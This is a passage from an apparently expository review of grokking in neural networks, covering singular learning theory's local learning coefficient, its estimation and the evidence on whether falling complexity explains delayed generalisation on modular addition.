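The loss w₁² + w₂² is regular. Both weights affect it, and the good weights form a disc of area πε. The other two losses are degenerate. With w₁², the second weight has no effect, so the good weights form a strip. With w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good weights form a cross. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the area of the disc by a factor of 10,000, the strip by 100 and the cross by about 10.

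A regular model with d weights has an LLC of d/2, and degeneracy lowers it. The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed loss halves. That is one bit for the disc and about a quarter of a bit for the cross.

Curvature is a different property from the LLC. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace adds up the curvature along every weight. Multiplying w₁² + w₂² by 100 multiplies the trace by 100 and shrinks the disc, but only the constant c changes and the LLC is still 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the trace is zero there even though the loss rises slightly nearby.

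Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. It therefore avoids the problem Dinh and colleagues raised, that rescaling two layers changes the norm and the curvature but not the outputs. However, the LLC depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that a region's coefficient is the smallest coefficient at any point inside it, so a neighbourhood that reaches a more degenerate solution takes that solution's coefficient.

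### Free energy

Bayesian statistics does not pick one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, based on how well it predicts the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. The probability of a whole region then depends on its volume as well as its fit. The **free energy** of a region is minus the logarithm of its total, before dividing by the total for all regions, and for large datasets it is approximately

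F ≈ n × L + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average training loss at the solution. A region with lower free energy is more probable.

If two solutions have the same training loss, only the λ log n term separates them. A network trained on 40% of the table for addition mod 53 has about 1,124 examples. Ignoring constants, a solution is then 1,124 times more probable than another if its LLC is lower by 1, and about 10³⁰ times more probable if its LLC is lower by 10.

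If the losses differ, the more probable solution can change as the dataset grows. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower per example and an LLC 5 higher than a simple one. With 1,000 examples, its advantage from the better fit is 10 and its complexity penalty is 35, so the simple solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 46, so the complex solution is more probable.

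The dataset stays the same size while a network groks, so that switch is not grokking. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) state in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that sample size does not stand for training time. In their simplified model, Zhang and colleagues instead use an "effective" n that grows with training, a link they describe as heuristic. In place of the LLC, they use half the number of non-zero weights. This value falls from p²/2 to p/2, or from about 4,700 to 49 at p = 97. They present it as an upper bound for a regular model, not as the LLC of a transformer.

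Watanabe also showed that the expected error of a Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, assuming a solution that is optimal for the whole distribution the data come from. A memorised table is optimal only on the training pairs, so λ/n does not describe its error on the others. A low LLC on the training set therefore does not by itself imply good generalisation. Determining whether the table or the mechanism has the lower LLC on that set requires separate evidence.

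### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

It is impractical to measure V(ε) directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around the solution and measure how much the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the training loss.
2. At each step, move the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss, pull them back towards w* with strength γ, and add random noise.
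3. Discard the early steps, then average the training loss over the rest.
4. Compute the estimate, nβ × (average loss − loss at w*).

The setting β controls how strongly the loss holds the weights in place against the noise. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n.

The noise pushes the weights toward higher loss until the gradient balances it. In the long run, a direction in which the loss rises as w² adds 1/2 to the estimate, one in which it rises as w⁴ adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. For a regular model with d weights, the total is d/2, which is the correct value.

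Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and whose exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested the product of two thin matrices of rank r, where theory predicts an LLC of 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its two coefficients were about 13% and 14% too small.

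His estimates for polynomials also came out lower than theory predicts. He attributes this to the limited range of inputs, which he thinks lets different coefficients give the same function. That seems wrong, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. A likelier reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are almost zero, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss. The sampler would then move along these directions almost as if they had no effect at all. An estimate can therefore fall when some weights come to matter very little, even if the true LLC hasn't changed.

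For most networks, the true LLC is unknown. Lau and colleagues found that an image classifier had a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy when they trained it with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum. They advise comparing only networks that share a context, ideally changing one factor at a time.

The sampler settings matter at least as much. When Cullen and colleagues repeatedly measured one trained network, changing only γ and the sampler's step size, the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. Estimates from different papers are not comparable because researchers use different settings, even for the same task. For addition mod 53 with 40% of the table, the rule β = 1/log n gives nβ ≈ 160, while Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30 and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets it to 2.

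Another difficulty is that the loss used in most grokking experiments has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, because enlarging the logits of a fitted network always lowers it. Cullen and colleagues avoid this problem by using squared error.

### Addition and a random operation

In October 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob compared the LLC of networks that had learned modular addition with that of networks that could only memorise. Their work inspired several of Lakkapragada's experiments.

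For addition, they trained networks on a range of primes p up to 53 and averaged five runs for each. The estimated learning coefficient rose almost linearly with p. The slope was about twice what they had calculated for the smallest possible solution, perhaps because the networks ran at least two circuits at once.

To get networks that memorise, they replaced addition with an operation whose answers were random, except that swapping the two inputs made no difference. They trained on 80% of the table. For tables up to 25 × 25, the estimate was almost exactly 0.8p², the number of training examples, plus a constant. For tables up to 40 × 40, the estimate stayed above that for addition in the same architecture, but the quadratic fit was worse. They suspect that the networks were too small to store so many answers.

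This is good evidence that a table has a higher LLC than a mechanism once p is large enough. Doubling p roughly doubles the mechanism's LLC and quadruples the table's, as expected if a mechanism needs a few numbers for each symbol and a table needs some for each answer.

The exact match with the number of examples deserves less weight. At p = 25, the training set has 500 examples, but a network that stores both orders of a pair as one entry has only about 308 separate answers to store. The estimates for addition were also off by a factor of two. And a network trained on random answers is only a substitute for one that has memorised part of an addition table and is about to grok.

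The number of circuits had little effect on the estimated local learning coefficient. At p = 53, the addition networks had between four and seven circles of the kind Nanda and colleagues found, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this by supposing that any one circuit is enough to solve the task. The good weights are then a union of several regions, and combining regions that shrink at the same rate does not change the exponent. This explanation is only approximate, because several circuits together gave a much lower loss than they would if each did the same job. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the result to hold only for a moderate amount of regularisation.

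If it holds, the LLC would barely change when a network discards a surplus circuit, even though the network's weight norm might fall. The LLC would then be a more specific sign of the change from table to mechanism than the norm is.

### The LLC during grokking

The LLC is harder to measure in the middle of training because the network has not settled at a minimum, so the sampler can slide towards a lower loss instead of exploring around its starting point. Panickssery and Vaintrob reduced this problem by restricting the sampler to directions at right angles to the gradient. They reported that the estimate followed the test loss closely, although they computed it from the training data alone.

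A commenter on their results objected that the start of generalisation was not visible in the LLC curve, even though test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The LLC did begin to rise more steeply, but the falling training loss could explain that. The objection is serious because replacing the table with a mechanism should lower the LLC. The networks also generalised early in training, which makes it hard to separate generalising from fitting.

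Cullen and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, each of which squares its input, on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 53. They used a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.00001, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. After the networks fitted their training data, the LLC continued to rise, reached a peak and then declined. Accuracy on the held-back pairs rose sharply during the decline, while training accuracy hardly changed. Runs with other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar curves.

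Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian. At first it closely tracked the LLC, and both peaked before the networks generalised. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the remaining directions. The two measures can diverge because the trace depends on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, while the LLC depends mainly on how many such directions there are.

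Because the LLC peaks early, its fall could be a cause of generalisation. But the curves are averages, and individual seeds may well have grokked at different times, so the curves don't establish that the LLC fell first in every run. They also lack a control group of networks that had the same weight decay and never grokked, as do the compression curves of DeMoss and colleagues. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition mod 53, and the 332 that didn't grok might have served as controls, but he computed the LLC only for the 168 that did, before and after grokking.

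Cullen and colleagues also found that networks trained with higher learning rates had a lower peak LLC and milder grokking. They measured grokking severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, and set it to zero if final validation accuracy was below 95%. A network that never generalised therefore scored the same as one that generalised immediately. The learning rate also changes the speed of everything else in training, so this is weak evidence that a high LLC delays generalisation.

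### Whether the formulas rank the two solutions

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. They derived formulas for both LLCs in terms of the modulus p and the number of hidden neurons K.

| Solution | Weights the formula allows to vary | LLC | Value at p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Output layer only | At most pK/2 | At most 27,136 |
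| Generalising | Both layers | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The formulas put the two solutions in the wrong order. The generalising value is about three times the memorising one because the formulas count different weights. The memorising formula assumes the hidden layer is frozen at its random starting values, so it counts only the pK output weights, which lowers the value whatever the network has learned. The generalising formula counts all 3pK weights, minus one per neuron because a neuron's incoming weights can be made larger and its outgoing weights smaller without changing the output.

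Cullen and colleagues call the larger figure a generic reference value and explain how the true value could be lower. If the trained network effectively has only K_eff distinct neurons, K_eff replaces K in the formula. The generalising solution then has an LLC below 27,136 if K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the neurons. This is quite possible, but the derivation does not require it. They also found that, at a fixed p, the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, so wide networks do not seem to contain a small solution plus idle neurons. The generalising solution would still have the lower LLC if the effective neurons were a constant share of the width, below one third.

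The derivation in the appendices also combines the weights into a set of matrices and assumes that different matrices always produce different outputs. Modular addition has too few inputs for this to be true. With p = 53, there are 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs for each, so the loss can depend on at most 148,877 numbers. By the derivation's method of counting, the LLC is half the number of independent ways these outputs can change, which is at most about 74,400. The formula gives 80,896, which exceeds this maximum. For the 1,124 training pairs, which the estimates use, the maximum is about 29,800 for both tables and mechanisms.

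Cullen and colleagues could test only the formula's shape, because the sampler settings affect the scale of the estimates. They confirmed that the final LLC grows linearly with p and with K, but pK/2 also grows linearly with both, so this result cannot distinguish the formula from pK/2. The evidence for a lower LLC after grokking is therefore the measured decline and the comparison with random operations, not these formulas.

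Those two sets of experiments also disagree about network size. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that LLC estimates rose only slightly with network size, not in proportion to it. The two sets used different networks and sampler settings, and nobody has established why their results disagree. The same LLC may indicate a mechanism in one network and a table in another. Lakkapragada mentions such a case in a wave-fitting experiment, where a wide network intended to memorise had a lower LLC than a small model intended to generalise.

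### The LLC as a description length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to description length. They use the two-part code of minimum description length, the model followed by the data given the model, and assume that the receiver already knows the network's architecture. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the length of an ideal code, based on the true distribution, by only

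λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded amount.

The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a finite list of models so that every possible model is within a distance ε of one on the list.
2. Give shorter codes to the models that occupy more volume in weight space. A model that occupies a share V(ε) of the volume takes −log V(ε) to state.
3. Set ε in proportion to 1/n. A finer list would cost more to state and would draw distinctions that n examples cannot support.
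4. Since V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ, stating the model costs about λ log n.

With an LLC of 100 and 1,000 examples, the leading term is about 1,000 bits. For a regular model, λ is d/2, which gives the classical (d/2) log n. Curvature affects only the bounded term, so with enough data the length depends far more on how many directions affect the loss than on how steep they are.

The theorem gives a reason to expect the LLC and compressed size to fall together, but it does not cover the change from table to algorithm. It assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and its λ is the value for that distribution. In modular addition, the true distribution is defined by the rule, not by a table that fails on unseen pairs. The theorem also requires every outcome to have at least some minimum probability, but wrong answers to a modular sum have probability zero. A realistic noisy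 version of the task would satisfy this condition, but ordinary grokking experiments do not.

For practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues argue less formally that a network with d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight if rounding may raise the loss by at most ε. Their argument compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of good weights. A cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the region of good weights if that region is long and thin, so the formula is a rough guide and doesn't guarantee that the loss rises by at most ε.

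They tested the relationship on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98 in fits that leave out some checkpoints. Models with a higher LLC were also generally harder to compress by other methods.

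The LLC rose as these models trained, so learning made them more complex. A language model still has many facts and patterns to learn, and the theory gives no reason to expect its LLC to fall unless a shorter solution replaces a longer one.

The Pythia results are a useful check on LLC estimates in networks where the true value is unknown. They also mean that the fall in LLC reported by Cullen and colleagues and the fall in file size reported by DeMoss and colleagues are not wholly independent evidence, because both measures depend on how far the weights can move before the loss rises.

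### Bayesian preference and gradient descent

Free energy shows which solution is more probable under Bayesian statistics, but not whether or when gradient descent will reach it. Cullen and colleagues treat these questions separately. They use the LLC to compare solutions, and they follow the path between them with measured training curves.

The usual link between training and the volume of good weights is the noise in gradient descent. When each step uses a small random batch of examples, its gradient differs slightly from the gradient for the whole training set. If this noise is about equally strong in all directions and the steps are small, training resembles the sampler that Lau and colleagues use. Over a long enough run, it would then spend more time in larger regions of good weights.

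This link is weak for grokking. Many grokking experiments, including the main run of Nanda and colleagues, use the whole training set at every step, so they have no batch noise. Even with small batches, the noise fades once a network fits every example closely, as it does during the long delay before generalisation, because each example's gradient is then close to zero. Weight decay is more likely to be what moves the weights in these networks, and it favours small weights, not large volumes. The solution it leads to may also have a low LLC, but that has to be shown separately.

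Even a process that did sample according to volume might take a very long time to move from one region to another. Lakkapragada borrowed an idea from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction is related to energy, to test whether the change in free energy predicts the delay. The relationship had a low R² across his 168 networks. This is not surprising, because the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between two states as well as the difference in their energies. He leaves measuring these barriers to future work.

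*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes results in which generalising solutions occupy much more of weight space than memorising ones, and the number of accessible states does not fall sharply between the two. If so, the delay in generalising does not come from passing through a narrow gap. A network could still take a long time to cross a wide region where the gradient provides little direction.

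The LLC describes how fast a region's volume shrinks as ε approaches zero, not how large the volume is. At the loss a network actually reaches, the constant c can affect the volume more than the LLC does. For example, a region with V = 1,000ε² has twice the LLC of one with V = ε, but it is larger whenever ε is above 0.001.

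## The argument that pressure toward simplicity selects the algorithm

The claim that falling complexity causes grokking rests on an argument with three premises:

1. After a network has fitted its training data, training continues to lower some measure of its complexity.
2. Of all the solutions that fit the training data, the one with the lowest value of that measure is the algorithm.
3. Training reaches that solution.

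If all three hold for the same measure, the network must eventually generalise, and the delay is the time training takes to lower the measure far enough.

*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, by Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses an informal version of the argument based on circuit efficiency, in which weight decay eventually leads the network to the mechanism. This version assumes the third premise, that gradient descent does not get stuck at a memorising solution.

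### Lazy and rich training

A network can fit its training data with or without learning new features. In **lazy training**, the weights change so little relative to their size that the output stays close to a linear function of the changes:

output ≈ initial output + Σ (initial slope × change in weight).

The sum is over all the weights, and a weight's slope is how fast the output changes as that weight changes. The slopes for a given input act as the network's features. Lazy training only changes how the network combines these features, while **rich training** changes the features themselves.

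Large initial weights make training lazy, meaning that the slope of the output with respect to the weights barely changes. For example, a network might have one weight w and output w². If w starts at 100, raising the output by 2 requires increasing w by only 0.01, which moves the slope from 200 to 200.02. If w starts at 1, the same rise takes w to 1.73 and the slope from 2 to 3.46.

A lazily trained network is a kernel method. It computes its output for a new input by combining what it learned from the training inputs, weighting each one by how similar its initial gradient is to the new input's. This works badly if the initial gradients have little to do with the task.

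Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a network can start out lazy and later become rich. Their theorem covers smooth networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The initial weights are α times some fixed values, where α is large, and the initial output is zero. With a small weight decay λ, training has two phases, which meet at about time (ln α)/λ:

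- Before this time, the network fits the training data using only its initial features, and behaves like a kernel method.
- Soon after it, the network comes close to meeting the KKT conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible norm. Every smallest-norm solution meets these conditions, but so can other solutions.

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so the delay has the same form as the one in *Omnigrok*. During the early phase, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction. While the weights are large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the data. Once they have shrunk by a factor of about α, a slight change is no longer enough, and the features have to change. Most of the drop in norm therefore happens before the network learns any new features.

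Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 97. It fitted the training set within a million steps and generalised after about ten million. With their learning rate (η) of 0.002 and weight decay (λ) of 0.0001, 1/(ηλ) is five million steps, which roughly matches when the network generalised. But the theorem doesn't cover this network, because the ReLU function has a sharp bend.

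Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, also analyse training with very small weight decay. They find that the network first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards a smaller weight norm while still fitting the data. This supports the first premise for weight norm, but it does not establish that the lazy solution generalises badly or that the later one generalises well.

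### Rich training without a falling norm

Networks can also move from lazy to rich training while their weight norm rises. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 90% of the pairs for addition mod 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm increased. The efficiency account is harder to defend here by supposing that the logits grew even faster, because the loss was squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets instead of favouring ever larger logits.

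Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as late feature learning. The network first fits its training data as well as its initial features allow, then learns better features. To test this, they multiplied the network's output by a constant, which makes training lazier without changing the initial norm. A larger constant lengthened the delay before generalisation and a small enough one removed it, both in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied and in the digit classifier from *Omnigrok*. Large initial weights may therefore delay generalisation because they make training lazy. In the transformer, however, the constant also changes the size of the logits, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feature learning.

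The explanation also accounts for why grokking needs a training set of intermediate size. Kumar and colleagues studied a task with D inputs in which the answer is the square of a single weighted sum of the inputs. A kernel method needs on the order of D² examples, but a network that learns features needs only about D. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. Between these sizes, a network can do badly while it is lazy and well once it has learned the right features.

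This account does not require any complexity measure to fall. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise describes a model in which delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay. The first premise is therefore well supported for weight norm when training uses weight decay, but grokking does not depend on weight decay.

### Whether the simplest solution is the algorithm

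The theorems on the second premise use margins. In the networks they cover, scaling up all the weights enlarges every margin, so margins can be compared only between networks of equal norm. Finding the largest margin at a fixed norm is equivalent to finding the smallest norm at which every margin is at least 1.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out exactly which solutions to addition mod p have the largest margin in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), these solutions all consist of waves. Each neuron uses a single frequency, and the network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

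For a fixed norm, a neuron contributes most to the margin when it uses a single frequency. Its contribution at each frequency is the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output. Splitting the neuron's weights evenly between two frequencies divides each strength by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two products add up to about 71% of the original.

The theorem gives a precise reason for a network to add with waves, but it has two important limits. One is that it uses the full addition table, which leaves no unseen pairs, so it does not establish that the algorithm has the smallest norm when the network sees only part of the table. The ungrokking experiments suggest that the algorithm does not have the smallest norm when that part is small enough.

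The other limit is that Morwani and colleagues use the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed norms. Two neurons with norms 3 and 4 have an L2,3 norm of about 4.5, compared with an ordinary norm of 5. Because each neuron's output grows as the cube of its norm, dividing an output among several neurons of the same kind leaves the L2,3 norm unchanged. It raises the ordinary norm, so ordinary weight decay pushes toward fewer neurons, an effect the theorem leaves out. In experiments with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, about 90% of a typical neuron's power was at one frequency.

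Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, studied learning from part of the table. They proved that a kernel method needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs to learn modular addition, because its initial features treat all symbols symmetrically and so carry no information about which numbers are neighbours. They also proved that two-layer networks meeting certain conditions generalise far better, and that such networks exist. The measure of complexity is again different, because the regulariser limits the largest single weight.

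### Latin squares and random tables

*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proving the second premise for ordinary weight norm. A Latin square is a q × q table in which each of q symbols appears once in every row and once in every column, as in the table for addition mod q. The network trains on a random fraction of the cells, and many different solutions may share the smallest norm that gives every training answer a margin of at least 1. Gu and colleagues asked whether all of these solutions generalise.

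For addition, even the worst smallest-norm solution approaches 100% accuracy as the table size q grows, whatever fraction of the cells the network sees. The same holds for every finite abelian group. In these groups, as in addition, order does not matter and every step can be undone.

In their proof, Gu and colleagues first construct a small network that adds by rotation, with a number of neurons proportional to log q, which puts an upper limit on the smallest norm needed to fit the table. They then show that networks within roughly this limit can make only a limited number of different patterns of errors. If a network is wrong on a constant share of the table, a random selection of cells almost certainly includes some of its errors, so it fails to fit the training data. There are few enough patterns that the training data almost certainly rules out all such networks at once. A short program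 that fits many random examples should generalise for a similar reason.

The theorem gives no guarantee at the sizes people use in experiments. The proof requires a quantity proportional to (ln q)²/√q to be small, but that ratio is about 2.1 at q = 97 and stays above 1 until q passes 5,000. Ungrokking at p = 113 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

The second premise fails completely when the table has no rule. If every answer is random and independent, the known answers carry no information about the others. Weight decay can still lower the norm, but it can only produce a more efficient table. A random Latin square is a harder test, because the known answers rule out some answers in the same row or column. Gu and colleagues proved that, even so, any learner's chance of reaching a fixed accuracy above zero on the unseen cells goes to zero as q grows. For 90% accuracy from 30% of the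 cells, their bound on that chance is already negligible at q = 97.

Whether a network generalises depends on the structure of the operation, not on how complicated its formula looks. Gu and colleagues randomly renamed the rows, columns and answers of addition mod 97. Written as a polynomial, the original is x + y, while one renamed version has 9,118 terms. All 30 networks trained on renamed tables memorised them and then generalised. Another 24 networks, trained on random Latin squares with equally complicated polynomials, fitted their training cells but scored below 0.14% on the rest. This is worse than chance, which is about 1%, because they repeated answers that already appeared in the same row or column. Renaming makes no difference because a network can reorder its weights to match the new names without changing their norm.

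Some tables follow a rule only in part. Gu and colleagues combined addition mod 2 with a random 32 × 32 Latin square to make a table of order 64. Networks typically got the mod 2 part of unseen answers right more than 98% of the time, but they got the whole answer right no more often than chance. A network can therefore learn a rule for one part of the answer while memorising the rest.

Even when a rule exists, the wrong solution can have the smaller norm. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a network that has two weights, u and v, for each input x, and adds (u² − v²)x to its output. The smallest weights that multiply x by 4 are u = 2 and v = 0, which add 4 to the squared norm. Weight decay therefore penalises the sum of the multipliers' absolute values, which favours solutions that use few inputs.

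This network grokked from 256 examples when only three of its 100,000 inputs mattered. When the answer depended on a random combination of all the inputs, the same type of network reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call *misgrokking*. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on both the task and the complexity measure, and low complexity in general does not guarantee it.

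### Whether training reaches that solution

The theorems do not combine into a proof that a network trained on modular addition will grok, because they cover different networks and measures.

| Result | Network | Measure | Training data | Does training reach the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Smooth, large initial weights | Weight norm | Any set the initial features can fit | Proved only as far as the KKT conditions |
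| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, squaring neurons | L2,3 norm | Full addition table | Supported by experiments |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Two layers, squaring neurons | Largest weight | Part of the addition table | Supported by experiments |
| Gu and colleagues | Embeddings and one ReLU layer | Weight norm | Random part of a very large table | Not proved |

Lyu and colleagues show only that the weights meet the KKT conditions for minimising the norm, while the result of Gu and colleagues requires the smallest possible norm. A network could meet the KKT conditions and still rely on a table. Trained networks sometimes miss the simplest solution. For example, none of the parity networks of Merrill and colleagues reached the four-neuron version. In the modular addition experiments that Dmitry describes, networks were more likely to get stuck memorising when the learning rate was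 small or the optimiser was not Adam. If that is right, the third premise depends on the training method as well as the norm.

Lyu and colleagues proved that training reaches the right solution in a simpler task, filling in a partly visible symmetric matrix. Early in training, the model is a memorised table that holds the visible entries, a copy of each in its mirror position and zeros everywhere else. If the full matrix has a simple structure and enough entries are visible, the model eventually recovers the hidden ones almost exactly.

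One experiment tested this on an ordinary multiplication table, scaled down, with 97 rows and 5% of its entries visible to the model. The model fitted those entries in about 10 steps and recovered the rest after about a million steps. Simplicity does select the rule here, but the rule only has to multiply one number for each row by one for each column, and modular addition is considerably harder.

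Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data instead and derive which features should grow. They consider a two-layer network with small initial weights. Early in training, the frequencies in each neuron evolve almost independently. If the three strengths at one frequency all have size s and their offsets match, s changes at the rate

Cs² − λs,

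where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The strength grows if s is above λ/C and shrinks if it is below. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, a strength of 0.02 grows and one of 0.005 dies away. Growth also speeds up as s increases, so the frequency that gets ahead first comes to dominate the neuron.

Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold that determines which neurons develop a wave. This selection differs from the one in the three-premise argument because the frequency with the most favourable initial conditions wins, and the calculation does not compare the norms of complete solutions.

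Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the pairs for p = 113, with random answers for a tenth of the training set. The results depended strongly on weight decay:

- At 0, the network learned every training answer and got none of the unseen pairs right.
- At 0.0001, it learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also generalised.
- At 0.0005, it generalised and lost the wrong answers.
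- At 0.001, training failed.

Wang and colleagues checked the calculation against full training on addition mod 7. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those it was the predicted one. They do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training. It also assumes small initial weights, so it does not fill the gap in the proof by Lyu and colleagues, which assumes large ones.

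### Grokking in ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features using squared error and weight decay. This is a difficult case for the argument because the weight norm falls and generalisation comes late, but no algorithm replaces a memorised table.

A model with two weights illustrates the argument. Suppose the correct answer is always 3x₁, the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training quickly brings w₁ close to 3, but w₂ has no effect on the training error and stays near its random initial value, say 5. For a new input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model then answers about 8 instead of 3. Only weight decay changes w₂, so the test error disappears slowly as w₂ shrinks towards zero.

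The same happens whenever a model has many more features than training examples. Some combinations of weights do not affect the training answers, and each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. The time to generalise is therefore proportional to 1/λ when λ is small, while the time to fit the training data hardly depends on λ.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. With a standard estimate for one data-dependent quantity, their formulas imply that the model fits its training data within about 1,500 steps and needs at least 12,000 steps to generalise.

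The part of the model that gives correct answers is already in place when the model fits the training data. Random material from the initial weights disappears later. The features never change, and the model computes a weighted sum throughout.

In this example, the weight norm falls without any change in the kind of solution, while other complexity measures do not fall. With the original inputs as features, the model's linear mapping number is exactly 1 throughout training. Its training loss depends on 100 independent directions, so its local learning coefficient is 50 both when it first fits the data and after it generalises.

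Ridge regression therefore shows that a falling norm and a long delay proportional to 1/λ, even together, are not evidence that an algorithm has replaced a table. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a similar timing law for linear models, including the effect of momentum, and found that the delay in modular addition followed it too. The same law can thus hold whether or not the mechanism changes. Part of the fall in norm during ordinary grokking may also be unrelated to a change of mechanism, since Varma and colleagues suspected that their network was shedding weights that neither circuit needed.

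But this kind of cleanup cannot fully explain modular addition. Ridge regression with fixed features is a kernel method, and Mohamadi and colleagues proved that kernel methods fail on modular addition unless they are trained on a large enough fraction of the table. Below that fraction, a lazily trained network could not generalise even if every trace of its initial weights were removed. To generalise, the network has to learn new features, and weight decay may be one of several pressures that lead it to do so.

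## Cases where complexity and generalisation come apart

In ridge regression, the weight norm falls even though no algorithm replaces a memorised table. Experiments on neural networks test more directly whether a complexity measure tracks grokking. Some networks generalise while their weight norm rises. In other experiments, the norm falls but the model never learns the right answer, or the norm doesn't predict when the model will learn it.

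### Generalising while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues saw the norm rise in a network that grokked under plain gradient descent. *When Data Falls Short* reports the same in one-layer transformers trained with knowledge distillation, which adds a penalty when a student network's output probabilities differ from a teacher's. The researchers trained the teacher until it grokked addition or subtraction mod 113, then trained the student on the same operation mod 107. Without weight decay, the student's norm rose throughout training, but the student still generalised, even from 20% of the pairs.

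These networks show that a solution can generalise and have a larger norm than the initial weights. They are weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the teacher had already grokked and could pass on part of its solution. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks trained on 30% of the pairs did not generalise within 15,000 steps. With 20% of the pairs and no teacher, they did not generalise within 30,000 steps even with weight decay. The students also generalised quickly, so they may never have formed much of a memorised table. The researchers conclude that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm, but in these runs the teacher may have done what weight decay usually does.

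Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) give a cleaner case in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. They trained a perceptron on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 97, with no teacher. They penalised the L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values) instead of using weight decay. The network memorised, then generalised, and its ordinary weight norm (the L2 norm) increased.

The L1 norm can fall while the L2 norm rises if the weight becomes concentrated in fewer parameters. Four weights of 1 have an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2. If one becomes 3 and the others become 0, the L1 norm falls to 3 and the L2 norm rises to 3. So the L2 norm does not always fall during grokking, even on modular addition. Its fall in the best-known experiments depends on the penalty they used.

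Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, deliberately made the weight norm rise. Golechha started with the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, which uses a three-layer network whose weights start at eight times their usual size. With weight decay alone, the norm fell and the network grokked. Golechha then added a small reward for large weights by subtracting 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the sum of the squared weights from the loss. The norm rose throughout, and test accuracy still improved long after the network had fitted its training data.

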